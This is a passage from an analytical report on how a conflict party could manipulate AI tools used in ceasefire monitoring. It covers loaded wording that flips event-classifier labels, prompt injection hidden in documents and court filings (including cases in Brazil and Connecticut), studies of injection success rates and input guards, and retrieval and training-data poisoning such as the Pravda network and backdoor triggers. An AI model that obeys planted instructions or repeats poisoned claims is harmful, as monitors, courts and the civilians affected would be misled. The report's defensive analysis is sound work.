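The study's most striking number, a 66.7% flip rate for the phrase "violating human rights" in Cameroon, comes from six cases, four of which flipped. Because the researchers pooled all six models, the six cases are apparently six models' labels for one event. The 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%, and even that is too narrow because it treats the cases as independent. A single event can't show how the phrase would affect the models' labels for other reports. The 50% flip rate for changing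 a verb to "engaged" is also based on six cases.

The Nigerian results are more reliable, but they too are based on far fewer than 1,000 events. The result for each phrase comes from 114 cases, which are six models' labels for about 19 events. Muki and Owolabi chose events that they had scored as fairly unambiguous, but they also seem to have chosen ones on which the models already disagreed. Labels for those events probably change more easily than most.

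Some flips may also not be mistakes. "Unprovoked" is partly a factual claim that the other side hadn't attacked first, and a human coder might also reconsider after reading it. The study doesn't compare the models with human coders on the reworded descriptions. Its flip rate also counts any change of label, so it doesn't show how often a battle was relabelled as violence against civilians. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a condemning phrase can change some small models' labels well beyond their usual noise, and that the effect varies a lot between models and countries.

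The adapted models' stability may not carry over to real news. They learned from, and were tested on, ACLED's descriptions, which trained staff write in a fairly uniform style. A press release from a party to the conflict would look very different. Muki and Owolabi also examined which part of the text most influenced AfroConfliBERT in 20 events. It was an action verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 60% of them and a punctuation mark in 40%, so the model may rely partly on the format of ACLED's entries.

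### Bias about who is acting

Some bias about actors also remained after training on conflict data. In Nigeria, both adapted models applied the label "violence against civilians" to state forces about 31 percentage points less often than to non-state groups. Muki and Owolabi describe this as a difference in "identical tactical contexts", but their measure compares only how often each kind of actor received the label, not whether the label was correct. If state forces fought more battles and attacked civilians less often than non-state groups did, a model that labelled every event correctly would still show a gap.

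A fairer comparison takes only the real attacks on civilians and measures what share the model recognises for each kind of actor. AfroConfliLLAMA recognised 6.6 points fewer attacks by Nigerian state forces than by non-state groups. AfroConfliBERT's gap of 4 points could be due to chance. Mistral, which had no special training, had a gap of 22.5 points. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT wrongly labelled state forces' actions as attacks on civilians 8.4 points more often than those of non-state groups. So the adapted models treat actors unequally, but by much less than the 31-point figure suggests, and not always in the state's favour.

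A model like Mistral would miss some of a government's attacks on civilians even when a rebel group reported them accurately.

### Checking a suspicious label

Asking a model to explain a label is a poor way to find out whether an adjective changed it. When an edit changed a general model's label, the model usually gave a new explanation too, but it cited the inserted phrase in only 8% to 18% of label changes. A monitor who doubts a label could check more directly by deleting the adjectives, running the description again and comparing the two labels.

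Human coders may not catch the problem if they see the model's answer first. In the terrorism study by Gu and colleagues, experts adopted a language model's suggested entries about 60% of the time, ranging from 40% for the location to 92% for the country. Experts who coded without seeing the suggestions still agreed with them more than 55% of the time, so the adoption rate doesn't necessarily show over-reliance. But a suggestion influenced by B's wording would look like any other.

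B can also cause a wrong entry by leaving information out. Gu and colleagues tested models on sources that gave no value for an item such as the number of casualties. Most of the models identified the value as missing only about a quarter of the time and otherwise supplied an answer.

### Stronger models

Muki and Owolabi chose small models because they are faster and cheaper to run. A service that labels thousands of articles a day has the same incentive. Croicu and von der Maase's forecaster also uses a version of Mistral 7B. But the study included no frontier model, so its flip rates can't be applied to the strongest systems of 2026.

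Other research gives only indirect evidence about larger models. Gu and colleagues found that larger models were not significantly more accurate, but this finding does not cover sensitivity to wording. Muki and Owolabi also cite Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), who studied how the language a user writes in affects ChatGPT's estimates of conflict deaths.

In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave GPT the materials of an appeal and asked it to decide the case as a judge. When they instead asked it to predict how 25 US judges would vote, it predicted that they would uphold the original decision less often than it had as a single judge. The people running the tool made that change in wording, whereas B can change only the documents. These results make some sensitivity to wording likely in larger models too, but they don't show how often a change in wording would reverse a model's conclusion about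 a conflict event.

### How a document can act as an instruction

B can also address the model directly. Prompt injection is text in a document that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction.

To label an article, the software typically gives the model the operator's instructions and the article's text as one sequence, and the model produces its answer from all of it. Developers mark where the article begins and train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, but that priority is a learned tendency, so a model may still follow a sentence in the article that resembles an instruction. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) explains in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) that, depending on how developers build a system, the model may obey such content as a command instead of analysing it as case material.

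Whoever writes the document can also hide the instruction from human readers. Software usually extracts all the text in a file, including white letters on a white background, tiny print, comments and metadata. Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned courts in 2025 that one party could give the court's tool guidance "that the judge never sees". Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reproduces the passage. Web pages that a tool retrieves can also contain hidden instructions.

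B might plant an instruction telling the model to give A's raid a particular label, or to leave B's own shelling out of a summary. This could achieve more than an adjective like "unprovoked", which is common in ordinary journalism, but it is also riskier because B would struggle to explain invisible text addressed to an AI system.

### How often prompt injection works

*Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) found that instructions hidden in exam files could make models fail even simple multiple-choice questions. Experiments in 2026 measured success rates on more realistic tasks.

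In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), the study closest to conflict monitoring, models turned industrial documents into structured records. Of 3,000 injection attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Attempts to falsify the output worked best, with success rates from 74% to 97% depending on the task. Customs classification, which resembles event coding because it assigns a document to a category, had the lowest average success rate, at 59%. These figures are averages over several models, so a particular tool could do much better or worse.

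Experiments with AI agents, which carry out tasks using email, files and other software, found lower rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacked runs went wrong according to an AI evaluator, and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. *LivePI* (2026) found that injections by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, but injections through a group chat worked on every model tested. The difference suggests that an attack's success depends on how the agent handles incoming text as well as on its model.

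The largest test was a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and the attack also met requirements for concealment, which is harder than getting one wrong entry into a record. But the participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which B normally couldn't.

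Even a low rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, ten attempts give 59%. These figures assume that attempts are fully independent, but copies of a text that has failed once will probably fail again. However, B can vary the text and use a fast service's published records to see which version worked. B could also practise on a model it can access. In the competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

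More capable models are not reliably safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The competition's organisers concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. A monitoring service therefore can't assume that switching to a stronger model will solve the problem, and would need to test the new model on the service's own documents.

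### Defences and their limits

Many services screen a model's input with a guard, a separate program that looks for injected instructions. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested guards on legal contracts with nine attacks that guards are supposed to catch. The guards reliably detected only the most obvious type, an open order to disregard earlier instructions. They were unreliable against less direct versions, such as text disguised as a message from another part of the software.

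Another defence is to clean the document before the model receives it. The National Council of Justice recommends that courts record the size, colour, contrast and position of all text, and pass only the normally visible text to the AI system. Staff should keep the suspicious text and record where it came from, because it may be evidence of attempted manipulation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) similarly proposes that the system convert funding applications to a standard form, and that any injection attempt it detects count in the evaluation.

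Cleaning should work well against invisible text, but it does not remove an instruction in ordinary type deep inside a long annex. It also leaves loaded wording in place, because such wording is technically no different from the rest of the text.

Checks on the output offer only partial protection. The council considers automatic filters useful for blocking passwords or confidential data, because a program can recognise those. A manipulated summary may contain nothing a filter could recognise, and CNJ warns that it can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has shaped it. Restricting the model to a fixed list of answers, such as six labels, stops it from writing propaganda for B, but it can still choose the wrong label, which may be all B needs.

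The council also recommends that each answer cite the page or passage that supports it, so that a person can check the answer. It considers human review insufficient on its own. Without cited sources, logs and warnings about suspicious passages, review can become a formality, especially where staff have many documents to read.

### Documents that the parties submit

A tool that searches the news may not pick up B's article. In a legal dispute or a negotiation, however, B can hand over its documents and expect the other side, the court or the mediator to process them.

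On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, ruled on a claim for R$842,500 in which the petition contained hidden text instructing AI systems to contest it only superficially and not to challenge its documents. This suggests that the lawyers were targeting an AI system that the defendant might use to draft a reply. AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reproduces an account by the court that developed Galileu, the AI tool involved. Galileu detected the text, kept it from the model and alerted the user, and the judge then examined the passage before deciding what to do.

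The judge fined the lawyers about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. An article from OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar association, calls the fine the country's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. The claim partly succeeded because the defendant had not responded. The next month, the bar association in another state, Rondônia, suspended a lawyer during an investigation into a similar allegation, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

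In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed a motion with instructions in tiny white text for any AI system to agree with it. According to Techdirt, he hid more text in later filings, then said he was auditing the court's AI systems. The judge withdrew his access to electronic filing and required him to file on paper, according to QLS Proctor's *Self rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026). OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) notes that the attempt could not have influenced the ruling because the court does not use AI.

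These cases show that people try prompt injection when they have something to gain. They can't be used to estimate how often it works, because most public cases are ones in which someone noticed the text. If an injection succeeded, the reader might see only a normal-looking summary.

Arbitration offers a similar opportunity. *Practical Exposure to AI* (AAA-ICDR (2026)), from the American Arbitration Association and its international division, describes an AI Arbitrator already available for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it, and human arbitrators are trained to review its analysis, according to the association's fact sheet (AAA (2025)). The system analyses only the materials submitted in each case (AAA, *AI Arbitrator*). This keeps out planted web pages, but the submitted materials come largely from people with a stake in the result.

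Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026) discuss hidden instructions as a risk in disputes, including arbitration, in *Prompt Injection*. No such case from arbitration or peace mediation appears to have become public. However, ordinary AI errors have already affected one award, which the Quebec Superior Court annulled after the arbitrator relied on legal authorities that an AI system had invented (A&O Shearman, *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration*).

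Suppose A and B each send the mediator a weekly log of incidents, and an AI assistant summarises them for the next meeting. If the assistant receives both logs together, a hidden instruction in B's log could change how it describes A's complaints. The mediator can reduce that risk by having the assistant summarise each log separately and by giving each side the other's original text. Exposing an attempt may be harder for a mediator than for a judge, because a mediator usually can't fine B and may need B to stay in the talks.

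B may not need hidden text. It can run several drafts of its log through a similar model and submit the one whose wording produces the most favourable summary.

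## Planting material that AI systems retrieve or learn from

A monitor who never opens a document from B may still get B's version of events from an AI assistant. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and every language model has learned from text its developers collected earlier, much of it from the web.

Suppose a monitor asks an AI assistant whether army A shelled a village on Tuesday. The assistant's search could return a page that A's opponent, B, posted on Wednesday. B may also have published so much about A over the years that the model learned in training to associate A with shelling villages.

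### Two routes from a web page to an answer

During retrieval, an AI system turns the monitor's question into search queries, a search engine ranks the matching pages, and the system copies text from a few of them into the model's input. The model then answers using that text and what it learned in training. B's page changes the answer only if it ranks high enough for the system to pick it and the model then relies on it over the other pages.

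Planted material can appear in AI answers within a day. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (Germain, 2026), a BBC journalist describes posting an article that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking. There were probably few other pages on the subject for them to use.

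The training route takes much longer, so B can't use it to get Tuesday's shelling into Thursday's briefing. Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, first has to find B's page and capture its text. The developer then filters the collected pages, removes duplicates and trains a model on the rest. Further training turns that model into a chatbot and may weaken whatever it picked up from B. For example, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, in July 2024, but it had learned from text only up to December 2023.

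The operator can undo poisoned retrieval by blocking the site, without changing the model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, argues that poisoned training can be fixed only by retraining the model in full, which is extremely expensive. That is probably too pessimistic. Developers regularly change a finished model's answers by training it a little further, and a model that retrieves good sources may base its answers on those instead of on the poisoned training data. But developers have to notice the problem first, and people who have downloaded an open model may keep using the old copy.

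### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to use both routes is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) dates its launch to April 2022. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

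The sites almost exclusively republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted about 20,000 articles in 48 hours and estimated that the sites publish 3.6 million a year. About 40 of the sites, such as Kherson-News.ru, are named after Ukrainian cities and regions. A tool searching for local coverage of Kherson could easily misclassify that site as a local outlet.

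Few people read the network's sites. NewsGuard cites an average of 955 monthly visitors for one English-language site, and 43 followers for the network's Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites were really aimed at AI systems. The methods used to reach search engines and crawlers fit that theory. Ridl, an online journal about Russia, describes aggressive search optimisation and the systematic insertion of links into Wikipedia articles, which Viginum documented.

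All of this is indirect evidence of intent. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan runs his own fake news sites and has reason to boast. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor paid by volume could also have produced millions of unread articles without intending to influence AI systems.

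### Two audits with opposite conclusions

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and sells data on false claims to AI developers, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. Seven months later Alyukov and colleagues published an audit that found little evidence of manipulation.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
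| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions, each repeated eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that counted as repeating a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers with a link to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found links to Pravda at fairly similar rates, but the rate at which chatbots repeated the false claims was more than six times as high in one audit as in the other. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how the chatbots responded when asked about those claims.

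Much of that probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard asked about each claim once as a neutral user, once in a way that assumed the claim was true, and once as a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. It reports only an overall rate. Some neutral prompts did produce false answers. For example, four of the ten chatbots answered yes to "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" (the video was staged). But a third of the prompts were malign, and those alone would have produced a 33% rate if they had all succeeded. Someone monitoring a ceasefire has no reason to write malign prompts, so they would probably see a rate below 33%.

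The definitions also differ. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov's team counted only answers that confirmed the claim. It therefore did not count about ten answers that cited Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting them would raise the 5% to only about 7%, so the difference in definitions explains at most a small part of the gap.

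Timing may matter more, because Alyukov's team ran their test on 22 April 2025, weeks after NewsGuard published the report that supplied five of their 13 questions. By then, anyone searching for those claims could find NewsGuard's rebuttal, and the chatbot companies had had time to react. In an informal retest published that November by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims from NewsGuard's report and linked to fact-checkers.

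Nobody seems to have put both sets of prompts to the same chatbots in the same week, so it's unclear how much each difference contributed. Alyukov's sample is also effectively smaller than it looks, because the 416 answers come from 13 questions and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and Copilot gave almost all the links to Pravda.

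### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, which are questions on which little reliable material exists, so that poor sources dominate the search results. The 96 answers to their three questions about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, contained no links to Pravda. NewsGuard's five questions produced 14 links in 160 answers. Five questions modelled on obscure Pravda stories, including one about 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 links in 160 answers.

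The researchers reason that if Russia had successfully influenced the chatbots by flooding the web, Pravda would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions, but it turned up only where there were few other sources. They also doubt that the network targets these gaps in coverage, because it copies everything from pro-Kremlin sources whether or not Western media cover the subject. They call the study preliminary and don't rule out deliberate targeting.

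The pattern is persuasive, but I think manipulation and data voids are compatible explanations. A propaganda network puts a poor page online, and a data void leads the search engine to rank it highly. A network that copies everything will fill some voids unintentionally. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of "Jepp Hansen", a Danish F-16 instructor whom Russian state media invented and reported killed in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. No reliable outlet had written about him, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

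Alyukov's team conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to meet this problem, because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics, but a ceasefire monitor asks such questions routinely. In the first hours after a shelling in a village that no reporter can reach, almost any question about it falls into a data void, and B may be the only party that has published anything. B can also limit other coverage by cutting the phone network or keeping journalists out.

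### Audits in 2026

The largest audit so far is by Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026) criticises earlier work for using few questions, not explaining how they were chosen and ignoring random variation in the answers. Greene and Shapiro's software generates questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports that they put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower still for those drawn from ordinary news. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

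Demos, a British think tank, got a higher figure by choosing stranger claims. It took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. One was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Five models gave a total of 3,000 answers, according to Miller in *AI Manipulation*. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026) in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. In 52%, the model rejected or debunked the claim. In another 30.9%, it discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

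OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw model from its finished product. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, accepts the one-in-six finding but attributes it to leading questions and rejects the inference that Russia set up the sites to deceive AI. The objection about models matters less for conflict monitoring than for public use, because monitoring services have reason to use small, cheap models.

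*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study by the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), comes closest to a monitor's work. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

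Those figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48% of such answers, or about 34% of all its answers.

One question was whether Russia had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. Claude answered that the Russian Defence Ministry said so, that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and that it could find no independent confirmation. That is about as good an answer as a monitor could get. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to reporting one as settled fact, so a monitor who asked only once could have received either.

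GDI says that no mainstream outlet covered the claimed capture because Russia never took the village. In the first hours after a real capture, though, the only sources might also be a ministry statement and two state agencies.

The low average in Greene and Shapiro's audit and the high rate in GDI's can both be right. Suppose a model repeats the false claim 70% of the time for the 5% of questions that fall into data voids, and 3% of the time for the other 95%. The overall rate is then only about 6%. That figure would be reassuring to someone who asks about the war in general, but misleading to someone who asks mostly about villages without reporters, because they would get false claims far more often.

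Two other findings suggest that a chatbot's choice of sources depends partly on which ones it can access. Researchers who put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots found that 35% of the answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled sources, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that leading newspapers in democracies usually sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to all. A chatbot can reasonably cite a state agency for what its own ministry said, but the agency is a poor source for whether the ministry was right.

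Models also differ in how easily propaganda fools them. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 75 questions about Russian propaganda, and The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models came top while Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model marked the answers, which could have biased the results in favour of Claude models, although human experts checked its marking. GDI's results show a similar pattern.

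None of these audits tested a conflict-monitoring tool. An assistant that searches only ACLED's records or a mission's own archive will retrieve a Pravda page only if someone has added it to those sources.

### Poisoned document collections

Controlled experiments have tested the effect of planted text once it is in the collection that a system searches. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues picked a wrong answer to each of a set of questions and added a few texts designed to make the system give that answer. Each text had two parts. One part made the search step select the text, and in the simplest version it was a copy of the question. The other part was a passage, written by a language model, that supported the wrong answer.

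dadaam's *I can make your LLM believe what I want*, a blog post on this kind of attack, gives the striking result: five malicious texts among 2,681,468 clean ones produced the wrong answer 97% of the time. The attacker didn't need to see the inside of the search system. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, but the model never had to weigh them against the other 2.7 million. The system passed only the five best matches to the model, so the planted texts could fill every place.

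The attacker in this experiment knew the question in advance and could add documents freely. B could easily guess the question, because after a shelling everyone asks who did it. Adding documents is harder. On the open web, B's pages have to outrank others, which is easier in a data void, where there are few competing pages. A mission's internal archive is safer if staff choose what goes in than if it automatically saves local news or the incident logs that both sides send.

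Later work has improved both attack and defence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs only one planted text per question. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers, so one planted text cannot affect how the model reads the others. This works while most of the retrieved texts are genuine. If B wrote four of the five, combining the answers gives B's version, as counting copied articles did.

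### Removing a planted claim

Blocking a site removes it from the search results, but an AI system may still retrieve the same claim from another source. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in 30 of 34 comparable answers without the list and in one answer with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13), although 34 answers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

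NewsGuard saw something similar on a larger scale when it repeated its audit in May 2025. Sadeghi reports that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the claims from other Russian propaganda sites. We would expect this because Pravda republishes other people's material. New domains also appear faster than anyone can list them.

Publishing accurate information where little exists probably works better than blocking unreliable sources. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial that asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, including wrong answers about war footage. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving wrong ones. A delay of some days may be tolerable for an election rumour, but by then a ceasefire briefing that relied on the wrong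 answer will have gone out, and correcting the chatbot won't fix it.

### From a web crawl into a model

There is much less evidence about training data, because most developers don't disclose what they train on. DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council think tank, therefore examined Common Crawl, a public archive that many AI developers use and that adds roughly 2 billion pages in a typical monthly release. The number of articles in the archive from Pravda's English-language site rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later.

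DFRLab tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which continues a text instead of chatting, had absorbed such material. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, as most pages are newer than the model's training data |
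| An RT article on supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of pro-China PR firms | Page shells without article text | No |
| A Chinese state television press release spread through Glassbridge sites | Full text | Almost word for word |

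The Glassbridge news pages load their text with JavaScript, a type of program that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it didn't collect the text. Pravda, by contrast, gives crawlers a directory of its pages.

DFRLab concludes that the training data of language models is already compromised and that Pravda's pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russia. I think the evidence supports a much weaker claim. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly release, they would make up one page in 50,000. Developers also filter and deduplicate the archive before training, which should reduce the number of pages from a network that publishes the same text many times, though translations may get through. Pravda's share of the pages could be much higher on a narrow topic that few others write about, but DFRLab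 didn't measure that.

A model that can reproduce an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true. The chatbot built on that model may still say that the laboratories are a Russian fabrication. DFRLab didn't compare the model's answers about biological weapons with those of a similar model trained without the article, so nobody can tell how the article affected them.

The failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's pages is also hard to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that developers don't necessarily use every page in the archive. That is true, but models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Llama could have trained on each Doppelgänger page once and learned some of the content without retaining the wording.

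Better evidence that publishing shapes models comes from governments that control whole media systems. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a 2026 *Nature* article that examines how state control of the media, particularly in China, influences what models write. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that models adopt the biases of such governments, especially when writing in those countries' languages. A government that produces much of the available text in its language doesn't need a secret network to influence models, but an armed group with a few websites can't produce a comparable share unless its language has very little text online.

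### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab also relies on a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with Britain's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute. DFRLab says the study found that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models, but the experiment was narrower than that.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they tried to teach the models to write gibberish whenever a short trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random words. A hundred of these documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

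Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to attack. The result makes that assumption doubtful. But 13 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, and the study did not establish whether the pattern holds for bigger models and more complex behaviour.

Changing a model's view of a war differs from teaching it to respond to a trigger. The trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so the 250 documents were the only evidence about what should follow it. If B wants a model to believe that A started the war, B's documents have to compete with everything else written about how it started, and the number needed may depend heavily on how much of that material there is. The trigger also doesn't affect the model's other answers, whereas a changed view of A would have to show up in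 answers to questions that B never anticipated.

An invented name falls between these cases. If Russian sites are the only ones that mention a pilot called Jepp Hansen, the training data contains nothing that contradicts them, and a few hundred pages might be enough for a model to learn the story. No experiment seems to have tested this with a wartime claim.

An analyst would never type the trigger phrase by accident, but B can put it in a news article that a monitoring tool will process. If the tool's model had learned to write gibberish in response to the phrase, the tool might fail to record the event the article reports. B would first have to get the poisoned documents into that model's training data and then wait for the operator to adopt the model, and the operator would probably notice the gibberish.

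In *Propaganda AI*, a paper on detecting slanted models, researchers came closer to changing a model's view. They gave a model a stance on a topic by training it further on a small biased collection of texts, without any unusual trigger. A small collection can therefore be enough for someone who controls the extra training, but B normally doesn't. The paper also describes an audit that looks for topics on which one model assigns high confidence to an answer that other models don't give. It flagged nine of 12 sensitive topics, but the differences may have innocent causes, and the audit would miss a bias that all the models share.

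### The language of the question

A model's account of a conflict can be lopsided even if nobody has planted anything. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes on Kurdish areas. The estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. Some answers also included denials that an attack had taken place, which widened the gap.

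Both numbers can be wrong, so the higher one isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers compared the answers with Arabic news reports and found that the model often failed to connect an attack with its own death toll. It may instead have given the toll of a better-known attack, or a running total for the whole conflict.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old and answered without searching the web. A simpler test on GPT-4 showed the same tendency, but the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Web search may reduce the effect, or it may introduce a similar problem, because a question in Hebrew tends to bring up Hebrew pages. Sadeghi describes tests in which chatbots did worse on news questions in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Sadeghi also describes tests in which they were especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where there are fewer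 reliable sources.

*Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) found that models had stable leanings on the Russia–Ukraine war that standard measures of factual accuracy didn't detect. A monitor can at least ask a model the same question in both sides' languages. If the answers give different death tolls, neither figure should go into a briefing until someone has traced it to a report.

### Training data for conflict classifiers and forecasts

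Models that sort and label conflict reports are often trained on far less text than chatbots are. The duplicate detector for Colombian news, for example, was trained on 2,245 articles. One per cent of that is about 22 articles, which a busy press office could write in a week.

B can influence the text that goes with a label, although it can't change the label itself, which the researchers or their coders assign. Suppose B's news agency uses an unusual phrase, such as "a cleansing raid", whenever it reports a real attack on civilians by A. Coders correctly label each of these reports as violence against civilians. A classifier trained on the articles may learn to associate the phrase with that label. B can then use the phrase in a report of an ordinary battle to have it classified as violence against civilians. A reviewer who checked the training data would find no mistakes in it.

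This is harder to do when a model is trained on ACLED's own descriptions, which will rarely include the agency's phrase, than when it is trained on the original articles. B also has to guess which articles will go into the training set and wait for the next version of the model. Loaded words such as "unprovoked" already change some models' labels without that preparation.

Forecasting models are probably harder still to poison. A few false events in one district will barely change a model trained on coded deaths from many countries over many years. To change it much, B would need to get a large number of invented deaths past UCDP's coders. The same false events could affect the next forecast more directly, as part of the recent history the model uses to make it, but that is ordinary input manipulation and doesn't depend on retraining.

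ConflictForecast learns its topics from about 5 million articles. Pravda publishes enough in a year to distort a collection of that size, but the researchers take their news from five named sources, so a Pravda article gets in only if one of the five carries it. A short list of sources is a fairly strong defence against bulk publishing, but a weaker one against a state agency whose reports one of the five routinely translates.

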